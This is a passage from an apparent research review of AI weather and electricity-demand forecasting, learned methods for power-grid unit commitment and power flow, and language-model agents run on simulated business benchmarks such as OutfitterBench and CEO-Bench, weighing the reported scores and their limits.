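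Aitken and colleagues tested the blend on each year from 2000 to 2024, after fitting it to the other years. Over all four weeks, it improved the Brier score by 5–10% over the static average, and improved a related score that gives credit for near misses by 20–25%. In the first week, the blend's Brier score was about 25% better than the static average's but only about 15% better than the updated baseline's, so part of the apparent gain came from information farmers already had. The advantage over the updated baseline shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks, or three in the 1965–1978 seasons. In 2000–2024, the blend also beat every fixed weighted average of its components, even when the researchers chose the weights with hindsight.

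Both AI models had trained on most of the years from 2000 to 2024, which could inflate these results. The earlier benchmark, though, found no sign that the models did better in their training years. The 2025 forecasts avoid this problem because the team archived them publicly as it produced them. That year the blend scored about 20% better than the static average on both measures. The lead was large because the stalled monsoon made the static average unusually poor, while the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year.

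### Scores of the systems now in use

ECMWF has run its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physical model since February 2025. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physical model's. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to an extra half day to a day of lead time. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength, so its errors in storm intensity are generally larger.

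AIFS still depends on the physical model for the estimate of the current atmosphere from which each forecast starts. When ECMWF upgraded the physical model in May 2026, it had to adapt AIFS too. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new ensemble version was less accurate than the old one, most of all in the Arctic. Even there, the new version's air temperature forecasts generally matched observations better than the upgraded physical model's did.

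Google reports that WeatherNext 2 performs about 10–20% better than its predecessor, which was based on GenCast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, compared WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperature forecasts over land for 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error score was 25% lower. But weather services usually correct such ensembles statistically before issuing forecasts, and a simple correction of this kind lowered the ensemble's score by 14%. WeatherNext 2's score was still about 13% lower than the corrected ensemble's.

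WeatherNext 3, the successor to WeatherNext 2, uses satellite images directly and produces a new forecast every hour. WeatherNext 2 relied on ECMWF's estimate of the state of the atmosphere, which is updated every six hours. Google reports that WeatherNext 3's error scores for rain are up to 50% lower than those of physical models, and says that live tests by the company Brightband found it the most accurate global model so far.

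### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models with good average scores might still do badly in the most damaging weather, such as heat beyond anything in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 when heat, cold or wind broke the local record for 1979–2017. The 2020 set has 162,751 heat records, although a single heatwave can account for many of them because each place and time of day is counted separately. GraphCast and FuXi forecast ordinary temperatures better than ECMWF's physical model at most lead times, but the physical model beat both of them and Pangu-Weather on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather passed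 the old record.

The main objection is that these AI models and the physical model produce different kinds of forecast. Training on squared error teaches a network to output the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 60% chance of 35 °C and a 40% chance of 41 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 37.4 °C. If the record is 39 °C, such a model would not predict a new one, even if it had estimated the probabilities correctly. A single run of a physical model produces one possible outcome, which may be 41 °C.

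In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on what had happened when that model gave higher or lower values. On extremes of temperature, wind, pressure and rain in 2020, forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings. The method used the same data for conversion and scoring, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contained, which is more than a user could have extracted in 2020.

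Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts more directly by testing models that already output probabilities. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. The statistical correction improved the physical ensemble's score by 14%. At lead times of up to five days, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also well calibrated, while records occurred about one and a half times as often as the physical ensemble implied.

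These scores depend heavily on which weather record the forecasts are compared with. ECMWF's operational analysis, used here, contains 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When the researchers scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage and did worse than the physical ensemble on some measures. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the reverse pattern in 2020. It clearly won when scored against ERA5 but did worst when scored against the operational analysis. Each AI model had partly learned the quirks of the record it was trained on.

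Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better test, since none of the AI models trained on them directly. WeatherNext 2 again beat the physical ensemble at forecasting record heat, by 10% at a lead time of three days and 19% at three and a half days. But about half of the record highs at the stations were still hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

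The evidence now favours AI ensembles for forecasting record heat, but it comes from a single year. The warning from Zhang and colleagues still applies to anyone who uses a single AI forecast without adjusting it. It is less clear how well AI ensembles forecast record wind, extreme rain or the strongest cyclones, because one year of data includes too few of these events.

### Electricity demand

Heating and air conditioning make electricity demand depend on the weather, and shortages do the most harm in heatwaves and cold snaps. A model's average error over a year is a poor measure of its accuracy in these periods. If its error doubled in 8% of hours, the average would rise by only 8%. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tests a new AI model on five grids and scores extreme weather separately. It defines a cold snap as at least three consecutive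 days with minimum temperatures in the lowest 5% for the month, and uses a similar rule for heat. These periods make up 6.2–9.8% of the test hours.

A definition like this also groups ordinary cold with disasters such as Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021 with temperatures about 8 °C below the threshold. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) tests another new model on Texas demand in 2024 and 2025, including an Arctic outbreak, a heat dome and a December cold snap. The test years are separate from the training years, but Uri is in the training data, so the test can't show how well the model would have forecast demand during Uri. The weather inputs are station measurements matched to each hour of demand. If the test supplied the measured temperature for the hour being forecast, it left out a major source of error, because a utility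 planning for tomorrow has only a weather forecast.

*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) reports that its model, designed to learn from few examples, predicted demand on unseen extreme days better than the baselines did on two US grids, PJM and ISO New England. This is weak evidence that AI would improve on current practice, because the model's designers ran the comparison themselves. Their sample forecasts also compare the model with four related statistical and learning methods rather than with the grid operators' own forecasts.

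Researchers avoid some of this bias when they compare models they did not build. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) uses Texas data to compare older neural networks with "foundation models", which are trained on large collections of data from fields such as finance and retail before they are applied to power data. This broad training makes it harder to rule out overlap with the test data. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) sets up about 359,000 day-ahead forecasts for parts of the English and Swiss electricity networks, but they all fall within the same 12 months and cover only one summer and one winter. A convincing test would compare several models with the grid operator's forecast over many separate heatwaves and cold snaps, using only the weather forecasts available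 the day before.

### Accuracy and decisions

Even a perfect hindcast score does not show whether a forecast improves decisions, because no one acts on a hindcast. A forecast has practical value only if it changes what someone does. If a utility would commit 112 MW under either of two forecasts, the more accurate one saves it nothing. The best response to a forecast can also differ from person to person. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start. A farmer who would be ruined by a failed crop may wait, while one with a secure income from other work may sow.

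To find out what a forecast changes, researchers have to observe people's decisions with and without it and count the cases in which it came too late. In 2025, the rains began in seven of the Indian grid cells before the first forecast went out. Aitken and colleagues reasonably left those cells out of the model's score, but the farmers there had no forecast to act on.

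## Computer experiments on running power grids

Power grids are good for comparing AI planning with strong conventional methods, because optimisation solvers already schedule real power plants and can prove a limit on how far each schedule is from optimal. There are four ways to use AI for this work. A program can predict part of the schedule and leave the rest to a solver, a neural network can replace the solver, a policy can learn by trial and error, or a language model can write and run the solver's code. So far, learned methods have worked best when an exact method completed or checked their answers.

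### Unit commitment and power flow as equations

For each plant i and hour t, a unit commitment program chooses u, which is 1 if the plant runs and 0 if it is off, and p, its output in megawatts. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, minimise the total cost over 72 hours:

Σₜ [ Σᵢ ( Cᵢ(pᵢₜ) + Sᵢ × sᵢₜ ) + 12,533 × Eₜ + 500 × Xₜ ]

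Here Cᵢ is the plant's running cost, Sᵢ is its start-up cost, and sᵢₜ is 1 in an hour when it starts. Eₜ is unmet demand and Xₜ is surplus power, both in MWh, so a missing MWh costs $12,533 and a surplus one $500. A plan must obey these constraints:

- **Demand balance:** Σᵢ pᵢₜ + Eₜ − Xₜ = Dₜ, where Dₜ is the demand left after wind and solar power.
- **Output limits:** minᵢ × uᵢₜ ≤ pᵢₜ ≤ maxᵢ × uᵢₜ, so a plant that is off produces nothing.
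- **Ramping limits:** pᵢₜ − pᵢ,ₜ₋₁ ≤ Rᵢ, with a similar limit on the way down. A plant at 100 MW that can add 50 MW an hour can't reach 200 MW in one hour.
- **Minimum times:** a plant that starts must stay on for a set number of hours, and one that stops must stay off.

This version ignores the power lines. On a real grid, generation minus demand at each node must equal the power leaving through its lines, and calculating those flows is the power flow problem. A common simplification, the "DC" approximation, sets the flow from node a to node b at

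f = (θₐ − θ_b) / x, with |f| ≤ F,

where θ is the voltage angle at a node, x is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and F is the most the line can carry. Operators can't simply choose a route for the power. If two lines join the same nodes and one has twice the reactance of the other, 90 MW splits into 60 and 30. If each line can carry 50 MW, the pair can carry only 75 MW, because the first line fills up early.

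The full "AC" equations are nonlinear and add voltage levels and reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but still loads the lines. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest plant outputs that satisfy the equations and limits. *Solving the Grid Optimization Competition Challenge 3 Problem* (Knueven, 2024) describes the hardest version, which combines on/off choices, AC power flow, reserves and the possible failure of lines.

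### Predicting part of the schedule

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran the unit commitment competition that Tang entered. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents it as a test of whether AI can speed up scheduling studies while keeping them accurate. Entrants worked with 2,621 three-day cases based on the Irish power system, with 51 thermal plants plus hydro plants and batteries. The cases included no power lines, and entrants knew future demand, wind and sun exactly.

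Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, describe the method that won. For each new case, one version of their program finds the 50 most similar past cases and calculates how often each plant was on at each hour in their optimal schedules. If the answer is close to always or never, the program fixes that choice, and a commercial solver decides the rest. The team set separate thresholds for each plant, just strict enough to keep the extra cost within 1% on a set of practice cases. They then tested this version on 525 unseen cases, which took the solver 60 seconds each on average without help:

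| Method | Choices fixed | Feasible cases | Average speed-up | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.19% | 0.25% |
| Fix every prediction | 100% | 11% | 421 | 78.8% | 99.4% |
| Fix those at least 90% certain | 86% | 100% | 13.9 | 2.7% | 96.0% |
| Fix those at least 99% certain | 74% | 100% | 4.1 | 0.21% | 1.1% |
| Separate thresholds for each plant | 79% | 99.8% | 20.8 | 0.48% | 6.6% |

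The gaps and speed-ups cover only feasible cases. Fritz and colleagues measure the gap as a share of the plan's own cost, so a gap of 79% means the plan costs nearly five times the proven lower bound. The speed-up of 20.8 is an average of ratios, and a few very fast cases raise it. Average solving time fell from 60.35 to 4.70 seconds, a factor of about 13.

Fixing every prediction fails because a single error can make a whole schedule infeasible. Suppose a plant must stay off for at least four hours once it stops, and the right schedule keeps it on all day. A prediction that turns it off for one hour in the middle of the day is 96% accurate for that plant, but the plant can't follow it. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finished fourth among 123 teams. The system correctly predicted about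 98% of the 3,672 on/off choices in each case, which left about 73 wrong, and only 31.6% of the schedules were feasible.

Infeasible answers can cancel a large speed-up. If a learned method takes a fraction a of the solver's time, and a fraction r of its answers are infeasible and go back to the solver, the overall speed-up is

1 / (a + r).

If the solver has to redo the 5% of cases where the network's answer is infeasible, the speed-up is at most 20, however fast the network is. When Fritz and colleagues held every prediction fixed, a case took 0.16 seconds instead of 60, but 89% of the answers were infeasible. If the solver took an average time to redo those cases, the whole process would be only about 1.1 times as fast as the solver alone.

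Za'ter and colleagues therefore added a repair program. It lengthens running and stopping periods that are too short, then switches on the cheapest available plants until there is enough capacity and ramping ability. Next, it switches off expensive surplus plants and calculates how much each remaining plant should produce, to confirm that the schedule works. Finally, it trims hours at the start and end of a run when a plant would be doing little. Repair alone made all 500 test schedules feasible, at a median cost 0.25% above the solver's and in 0.16% of its time. Using the repaired schedule as the solver's starting point, and holding the most certain choices fixed, cut the median excess cost to 0.07% and took 1.46% of the solver's usual time. That is about 68 times as fast as the solver alone, but the solver was HiGHS, which is free and generally slower than the commercial one Fritz and colleagues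 used.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning did much worse on the same Irish data when trained from scratch. Pramita and O'Sullivan kept only the 51 thermal plants and tested two standard learning methods on 100 unseen cases. The optimal schedules ran 12.9 plants on average, while the learned policies ran about twice as many and cost 39–64% more. A simple rule did far better by switching on plants in order of average cost until they covered demand plus a small margin. Its schedules cost 1.6–7% more than the optimum, or 10–24% more with penalties for unmet demand and surplus power.

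The researchers attribute much of the waste to how the policies explore during training, when they switch plants on and off at random to find out what works. Losing a needed plant costs $12,533 for each missing MWh, while keeping a spare one running typically costs $1,000–3,000 an hour. It therefore pays to run spare plants as protection against the policy's own random errors, which stop once training ends. To test this, Pramita and O'Sullivan added random switching to the training of an economical policy, and the number of plants it ran rose from 15 to between 17 and 19. The explanation is incomplete, because one variant with little randomness ran 26–27 plants instead of the predicted 18–19. The waste also persisted when the reward was exactly the solver's objective, so checking the stated goal would not have revealed it.

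Training a policy only to copy the solver's schedules was a better start, but the policy served just 98.6% of demand, which made it appear to cost 0.9% less than the optimum. It left 2,453 MWh unserved in each three-day case, which would cost about $31 million at the stated penalty. Cautious further training by trial and error brought the cost to 2.6% above the optimum, or 5.2% with penalties. Still, only 71% of cases had less than 1 MWh of unmet demand.

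The improved policy was more useful as a guide to the solver. When it set plants to stay off wherever its confidence was high, the solver ran 3.8–8.5 times as fast, and the average cost was within 0.10–0.25% of the best known plan's. The policy trained only to copy did about as well on average at one setting, but its worst plan cost 28% more than the best known plan, compared with 4.5% more for the improved policy at a similar speed.

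The "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests tested how well controllers could keep a simulated grid running from moment to moment. One way to relieve an overloaded line is to change how lines connect inside a substation, which changes how the power splits between them. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) reports that the French grid operator RTE started the contests, and that in 2019 a controller scored zero if the network failed. The 2019 grid had 20 lines and five generators. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, and one winning team used a neural network to shortlist actions and an optimisation algorithm to choose among them.

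Later winners relied more on search. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports that the 2019 winner used deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, while a 2022 winner searched a tree of possible future actions in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The paper's own tests use the small 2019 grid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a controller that acts only when the grid is in danger. These contests helped researchers develop methods, but results on a grid with 14 substations give little evidence of how a method would perform on one with thousands.

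### A neural network in place of the solver

GENCO, a neural network from IBM Research and its partners, computes power flow and optimal power flow on grids of up to 10,000 nodes. It first estimates the voltages and, where needed, the plants' outputs (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, *GENCO*, 2026). The physical equations then give the line flows, and the network uses any mismatch between power in and power out at a node as an input to its next correction. The network is trained to match a conventional solver's answers and to keep the mismatches small, but nothing guarantees that they reach zero.

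For power flow, the smallest version of GENCO was slower than a conventional AC solver on a 14-node grid but 28–29 times as fast on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 nodes. Its average mismatch of about 1 MW per node was similar to the DC approximation's. It took about twice as long as the DC calculation but also gave voltages and reactive power. For optimal power flow, a medium-sized version was 15–81 times as fast as the AC solver, depending on the grid.

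The speed comparison is fairer than in earlier work. Puech and colleagues ran the conventional solver on an 84-core processor, while they say previous studies compared a graphics chip with a solver running on a single core. But the figures measure the time per case in a large batch, and they exclude the network's training time.

Brookhaven Lab's news release *From Vision to Reality* gives a speed-up of up to 85 times for optimal power flow, with an optimality gap of 0.3% or less. The paper gives a speed-up of 81 times, for the medium-sized version of the model, which has 5 million parameters. The paper's optimality gap comes from a different test, which used a version with 20 million parameters and a set of cases in which generating costs never change.

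A small average error can also hide dangerously large ones. In power flow tests on a 118-node grid, GENCO's average mismatch was below 1% of the average power at a node, but its worst mismatches were often several times that power. Brookhaven Lab therefore recommends using GENCO alongside a conventional solver. GENCO evaluates every scenario, a program flags answers with large mismatches or broken limits, and the AC solver recomputes those. As with infeasible schedules, recomputing cases reduces the speed-up. If GENCO is 29 times as fast as the solver, the overall speed-up is about 12 when the check flags 5% of cases and about 4 when it flags 20%. Checking the physics is quick because it only requires putting the answer into the equations, but it doesn't show whether a cheaper plan exists.

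GENCO can also estimate a grid's current state from incomplete measurements, and it always returns an estimate, even when the standard method fails to converge. Its error was about 10% higher in those cases than in the rest. Having an estimate in such cases is useful, but operators can also take a failure to converge as a warning that their data may be inadequate. A system that always returns an estimate needs another way to warn them.

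### From test grids to real ones

GENCO worked well with more outages than it had trained on. Puech and colleagues trained it on a 2,000-node model of Texas with up to two components missing, then tested it with up to 20 missing. The DC approximation's median relative mismatch was 2.85 times GENCO's with one outage and 1.5 times GENCO's with 20. With ten outages, GENCO balanced power to within 1% at 84% of the nodes in the comparison, against 69% for the DC approximation.

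The researchers simulated an unusual number of outages, but they removed components at random from across the grid and excluded cases in which part of the grid became isolated. A storm can destroy neighbouring lines together, and one overload can cause the next, so the hardest real emergencies may look quite different.

Unfamiliar grids increased GENCO's errors far more than extra outages did. When trained only on the 118-node grid, GENCO had an average mismatch on that grid of 0.27 MVA per node (megavolt-amperes, which combine real and reactive power). The mismatch was about 49 MVA on a 57-node grid it had not been trained on, and about 870 MVA on a 500-node grid. Training on pieces of ten different grids helped, but on the 118-node grid, which was new to this version, the mismatch in real power was still 11.07 MW, compared with 2.30 MW for the DC approximation. After further training on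 1,000 examples from that grid, GENCO's mismatch fell to 1.93 MW.

The strongest test used data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network, simplified to about 1,200 nodes. On artificial cases built from that network, GENCO's average mismatch was 1.1 MW, well below the DC approximation's 2.89 MW. On real operating data from 2024, GENCO did worse than the DC approximation, with a mismatch of 3.36 MW compared with 2.90 MW, even after further training on 15,000 real cases. The result shows only that GENCO can provide voltages while coming close to the accuracy of an approximation that takes little compute, though Brookhaven Lab calls the system "proven on a real grid". One year of records also probably includes few severe emergencies.

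Scheduling methods can also perform worse on another grid. Fritz and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that had achieved average speed-ups above 200, with gaps rarely above 0.1%, on systems of up to 6,151 nodes. On the Irish cases, its average speed-up was 7 and its average gap was 5.4%. They suggest that the earlier results were better because the solver took longer on the larger systems, which left more time to save, and because the 24-hour schedules were easier to predict than 72-hour ones.

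The Irish cases are also unrealistic because they assume perfect forecasts. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's tests, the optimal schedules kept only about 3% more capacity running than demand required. Under the newsvendor rule, a utility with imperfect forecasts would want a larger margin, so some of the learned policies' spare plants would be useful reserve. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the policies' waste, though it doesn't show by how much.

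### Language models that write the solver's code

*Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Xavier and Qiu, 2026) describes AI agents from Argonne National Laboratory and was presented in July 2026 at a software conference of the US energy regulator, FERC. The agents are meant to speed up planning studies, as over 2,060 gigawatts of generation and storage are waiting to connect to US grids. A planner describes a study in ordinary language, and the language model writes code for UnitCommitment.jl, Argonne's scheduling package, which builds the cases and runs a conventional solver to do the mathematics. The agent then compares the results, proposes changes, tests them and drafts a report for a person to review. The system logs every step.

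Gao and colleagues reject neural networks as solvers because they consider the networks too inaccurate and expect the power industry to refuse black-box results in tasks such as market clearing. These are good reasons, but their other argument, that most grid problems are NP-hard, is weaker because conventional solvers handle such problems every day. They demonstrated the agents but reported no speed-up, optimality gap or share of feasible answers, and they say a fair test of agents against experts is still needed.

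An exact solver can still return a bad plan if the agent's code describes the wrong problem. For example, if the code leaves out a line limit, the solver can return a plan that has an optimality gap of zero but would overload the line. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out that neither a person skimming the explanation nor a language model acting as judge would notice such an error. Its evaluator therefore recomputes the physics from the original case and lists every violation.

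Other tests use different scores, some of which are less strict. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) asks models for the optimal power flow directly and reports the percentage of constraints they satisfy. A model could score 99% without producing any feasible plans. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) runs the model's code and compares one number with the output of a trusted program. A match doesn't establish that the code included every limit.

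The inverted signs that Tang found were in UnitCommitment.jl, the package that Argonne's agents use, and version 0.4.2 corrects them.

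## Language-model agents managing a business alone

The effects of a shop manager's decisions accumulate over months. Money spent on stock in April, for example, is not available for repairs in May. Researchers mostly test language-model agents on this kind of work in simulated businesses, because nobody can rerun a real shop's summer with a different manager. In a simulation, they can give several models and a fixed rule the same weather and random events, then compare how much money each has at the end. They can also go back to a single day, reverse one decision and see what changes. However, simulated customers behave as the designers decided, so a good score is only indirect evidence about real shops.

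### The OutfitterBench rental shop

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) had seven models run a simulated Beijing shop that rents out tents, sleeping bags, chairs and other outdoor equipment. Each model started with 3,000 yuan and 27 pieces of equipment, and received about 1,100 booking requests over 200 days. It chose which bookings to accept, set most of the prices, bought and sold equipment from a catalogue of 46 products, and decided how much equipment to hold back from walk-in customers. The products come from real listings on the shopping site Taobao and the weather from Beijing's records, but the designers chose the customers' budgets and tastes. The model started each day in a new session and could learn about earlier days only from the shop's records and its own notes.

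Two rules make the job difficult. Returned equipment needs cleaning, so it can never go out again on the day it comes back. The equipment that the shop owns or has on order also can't have cost more than 2,142 yuan in total, so an agent that has reached the limit must sell something before it can buy a chair. The booking software doesn't check whether the equipment will be there. If the shop lets a customer down, it owes compensation of

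(1 − 0.75 × min(N/7, 1)) × G,

where N is the number of days' notice and G is the first day's rent for the missing items. Cancelling a week ahead costs a quarter of G, and failing on the day costs all of it.

The score is the shop's final cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus what it owes and minus its starting value of 3,397 yuan. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that rents out 12 products at constant prices. It accepts a booking if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and a calendar shows enough equipment, with a day between rentals. The agents and the rule ran the shop in two worlds, which had the same rules but different random events:

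| Manager | Gain in world 1 (yuan) | Gain in world 2 (yuan) | Average gain (yuan) | Average bookings served | Bookings honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 | 2,557 | 253.5 | 96% |
| Fixed rule | 1,104 | 1,135 | 1,120 | 156.5 | 92% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 | 947 | 206.5 | 94% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 | 736 | 263 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 | 636 | 296.5 | 91% |
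| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 | 155 | 238.5 | 81% |
| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 | −231 | 243.5 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | −573 | 294.5 | 79% |

Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat the rule in both worlds. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek served the most bookings, but this didn't lead to more profit. The rule served the fewest and took in less rent than either of them, but its costs were much lower. It may also have had an unfair advantage, because its designers built the shop too, and its prices and stock levels may reflect knowledge that no agent had on the first day.

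Even the best agent made a simple scheduling mistake. On day 78 of one run, GPT 6.1 Sol promised the shop's only long-running lantern to a customer for days 90–92. On day 82 it looked up that booking, then accepted another for days 89–92 and said the shop could cover it. It noticed the clash on day 88 but failed to renegotiate the earlier booking, and the new customer collected the lantern on day 89. The shop cancelled the earlier booking on day 90 and paid 40.50 yuan in compensation. Under the compensation formula, cancelling on day 83 would have cost about 10 yuan. Huang and colleagues replayed the decision and confirmed that declining the second request would have left the lantern available for the first customer.

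DeepSeek's mistake with the cleaning rule is more worrying, because it had followed the rule before replacing it with a false one. By day 39 of the same world, it had written the rule down and cancelled two bookings to comply with it. On day 178, it had one chair ready for a booking that needed three, and the others were due back on the day of the pickup. DeepSeek inferred from the booking's confirmed status that equipment could go out on the day it returned, and recorded this as a rule in its notes. The chairs came back on time, but they were still being cleaned when the customer was due, and the shop paid 16 yuan. Forgetting doesn't explain the mistake, because the instructions that every agent received each day included the cleaning rule and said that a confirmed booking does not guarantee equipment.

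Claude Opus 5.5 kept a much more reliable schedule but charged too little. Huang and colleagues found 77 bookings that Opus and GPT 6.1 Sol had both completed for the same customer, dates and equipment. Opus charged less in 75 of them, and its total rent was 30% lower in one world and 37% lower in the other. It charged 33 yuan for each of two four-day rentals of a table, chairs and cookware, while GPT 6.1 Sol charged 60. Opus later passed up other offers because the cookware was committed to these rentals. After a customer rejected a quote, Opus repeatedly recommended lower prices in its notes. The comparison leaves out customers who refused the higher price, so it somewhat exaggerates what Opus could have gained by charging more.

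GPT 6 Luna was slow to act on its own analysis. On day 49, when it owned a comfortable chair model that had cost 103 yuan, it worked out that a similar one costing 36 yuan could be a good purchase. It didn't buy the cheaper chairs until day 116. In the meantime, walk-in customers asked for 141 comfortable chairs. GPT 6 Luna supplied 16 of them, and GPT 6.1 Sol supplied 46 in its own shop.

Each model ran only once in each world, which is too few runs to rank the models in the middle of the table. MiMo's gain fell from 1,198 yuan in one world to 274 in the other. GPT 6.1 Sol's lead over the rule is more convincing because it was above 1,350 yuan in both worlds. The agents had 43 business tools but could not write and run programs, so the results may understate what the same models could do with ordinary coding tools.

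### Four other simulated businesses

Other tests use different businesses and comparisons. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages the finances of a lending company. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a small firm that takes on contract work, and in *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), it runs a software startup. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, it runs a single vending machine. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate of what a good human strategy would earn in that test.

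| Test | Starting money | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, March 2026 | $15 million | 132 months | Two finance professionals, who both survived | 16% of the models' runs survived |
| YC-Bench, April 2026 | $200,000 | 1 year | A rule that always takes the best-paid job | 5 of 12 models made a profit on average |
| CEO-Bench, mid-2026 | $1 million | 500 days | A fixed rule, which ended with $15.8 million | Best run of the best model ended with $12.6 million |
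| Vending-Bench 2, September 2026 | $500 | 1 year | Estimated $63,000 for a good human strategy | Best model averaged $15,515 |

Each month in EnterpriseArena, the agent can either close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for a loan or investment, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, and the economy worsens after about three years. Two professionals closed the books in 94% of months and raised most of their money before the downturn. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months, and it did not survive any run. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters forecast constantly but never closed the books, and it survived one run out of five. A Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters survived four out of five, with an average score about half that of the professionals.

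Most runs failed, whether the survival rate is taken as the 16% that Han and colleagues report overall or as 19%, the average of the rates they list for the 11 models. The comparison with people is weaker because it rests on two professionals, one with over 8 years of experience and the other with over 14. The two experts who checked the simulator's accounts had the same years of experience, so the professionals may be the same people and may have known how the simulator worked.

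YC-Bench tests whether an agent learns which clients to avoid. About a third of the clients are dishonest, and once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows at least threefold. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ending the year with an average of $1.27 million. It usually recorded the dishonest clients within 25 turns, though in one run it later accepted a job from a client on its blacklist. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had enough money left for a month, then took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully.

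Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure resembled DeepSeek's trouble with the chairs. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without checking any of them. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But they also instructed the agents to run several tasks at once when possible, even though an employee with two tasks works at half speed on each. Sonnet's rule was better than this advice, so part of the failure may be due to the instructions.

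Giving models more memory does not clearly help. In tests by He and colleagues, three of four models did best when they could see 30 past turns and one did best with 20, and all four did worse with more. In *Vending-Bench*, the forerunner of Vending-Bench 2, Backlund and Petersson (2025) also found no clear link between a model's breakdowns and when its context window filled up.

CEO-Bench is the broadest of the tests. The agent sets prices, advertising, research and support for 26 groups of customers whose preferences it can't see, while competitors keep raising what customers expect. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the initial $1 million. Some models' results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice, both times around day 190. No model tested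 in a 50-day version finished with more than it started with, so the length of the task was not the only problem.

The fixed rule in CEO-Bench also benefited from hindsight. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best, while the agents had to succeed without practice runs. The rule's $15.8 million result shows that a simple policy can do well in this market, but not that a newcomer could easily find it.

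Success in one simulation does not reliably predict success in another. GPT-5.4 was among the top three in YC-Bench and never went bankrupt, but it failed every run of EnterpriseArena. Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs, yet had the second-best survival rate in EnterpriseArena. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because YC-Bench tells the agent that it must always have work in progress, which would have discouraged the passivity that made GPT-5.4 fail as a finance chief in EnterpriseArena. The software used to run the model also affects results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in CEO-Bench when Chen and colleagues ran them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer steps per simulated day.

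### Progress across model generations

Early agents often broke down completely. In Backlund and Petersson's tests from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. The best models in Vending-Bench 2 now work at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. They have to find suppliers online, negotiate by email, stock the vending machine and handle refunds, while some suppliers cheat or go out of business.

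Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the company's leaderboard give these averages over five or six runs as of late September 2026:

| Model family | Final balance of successive models |
|---|---|
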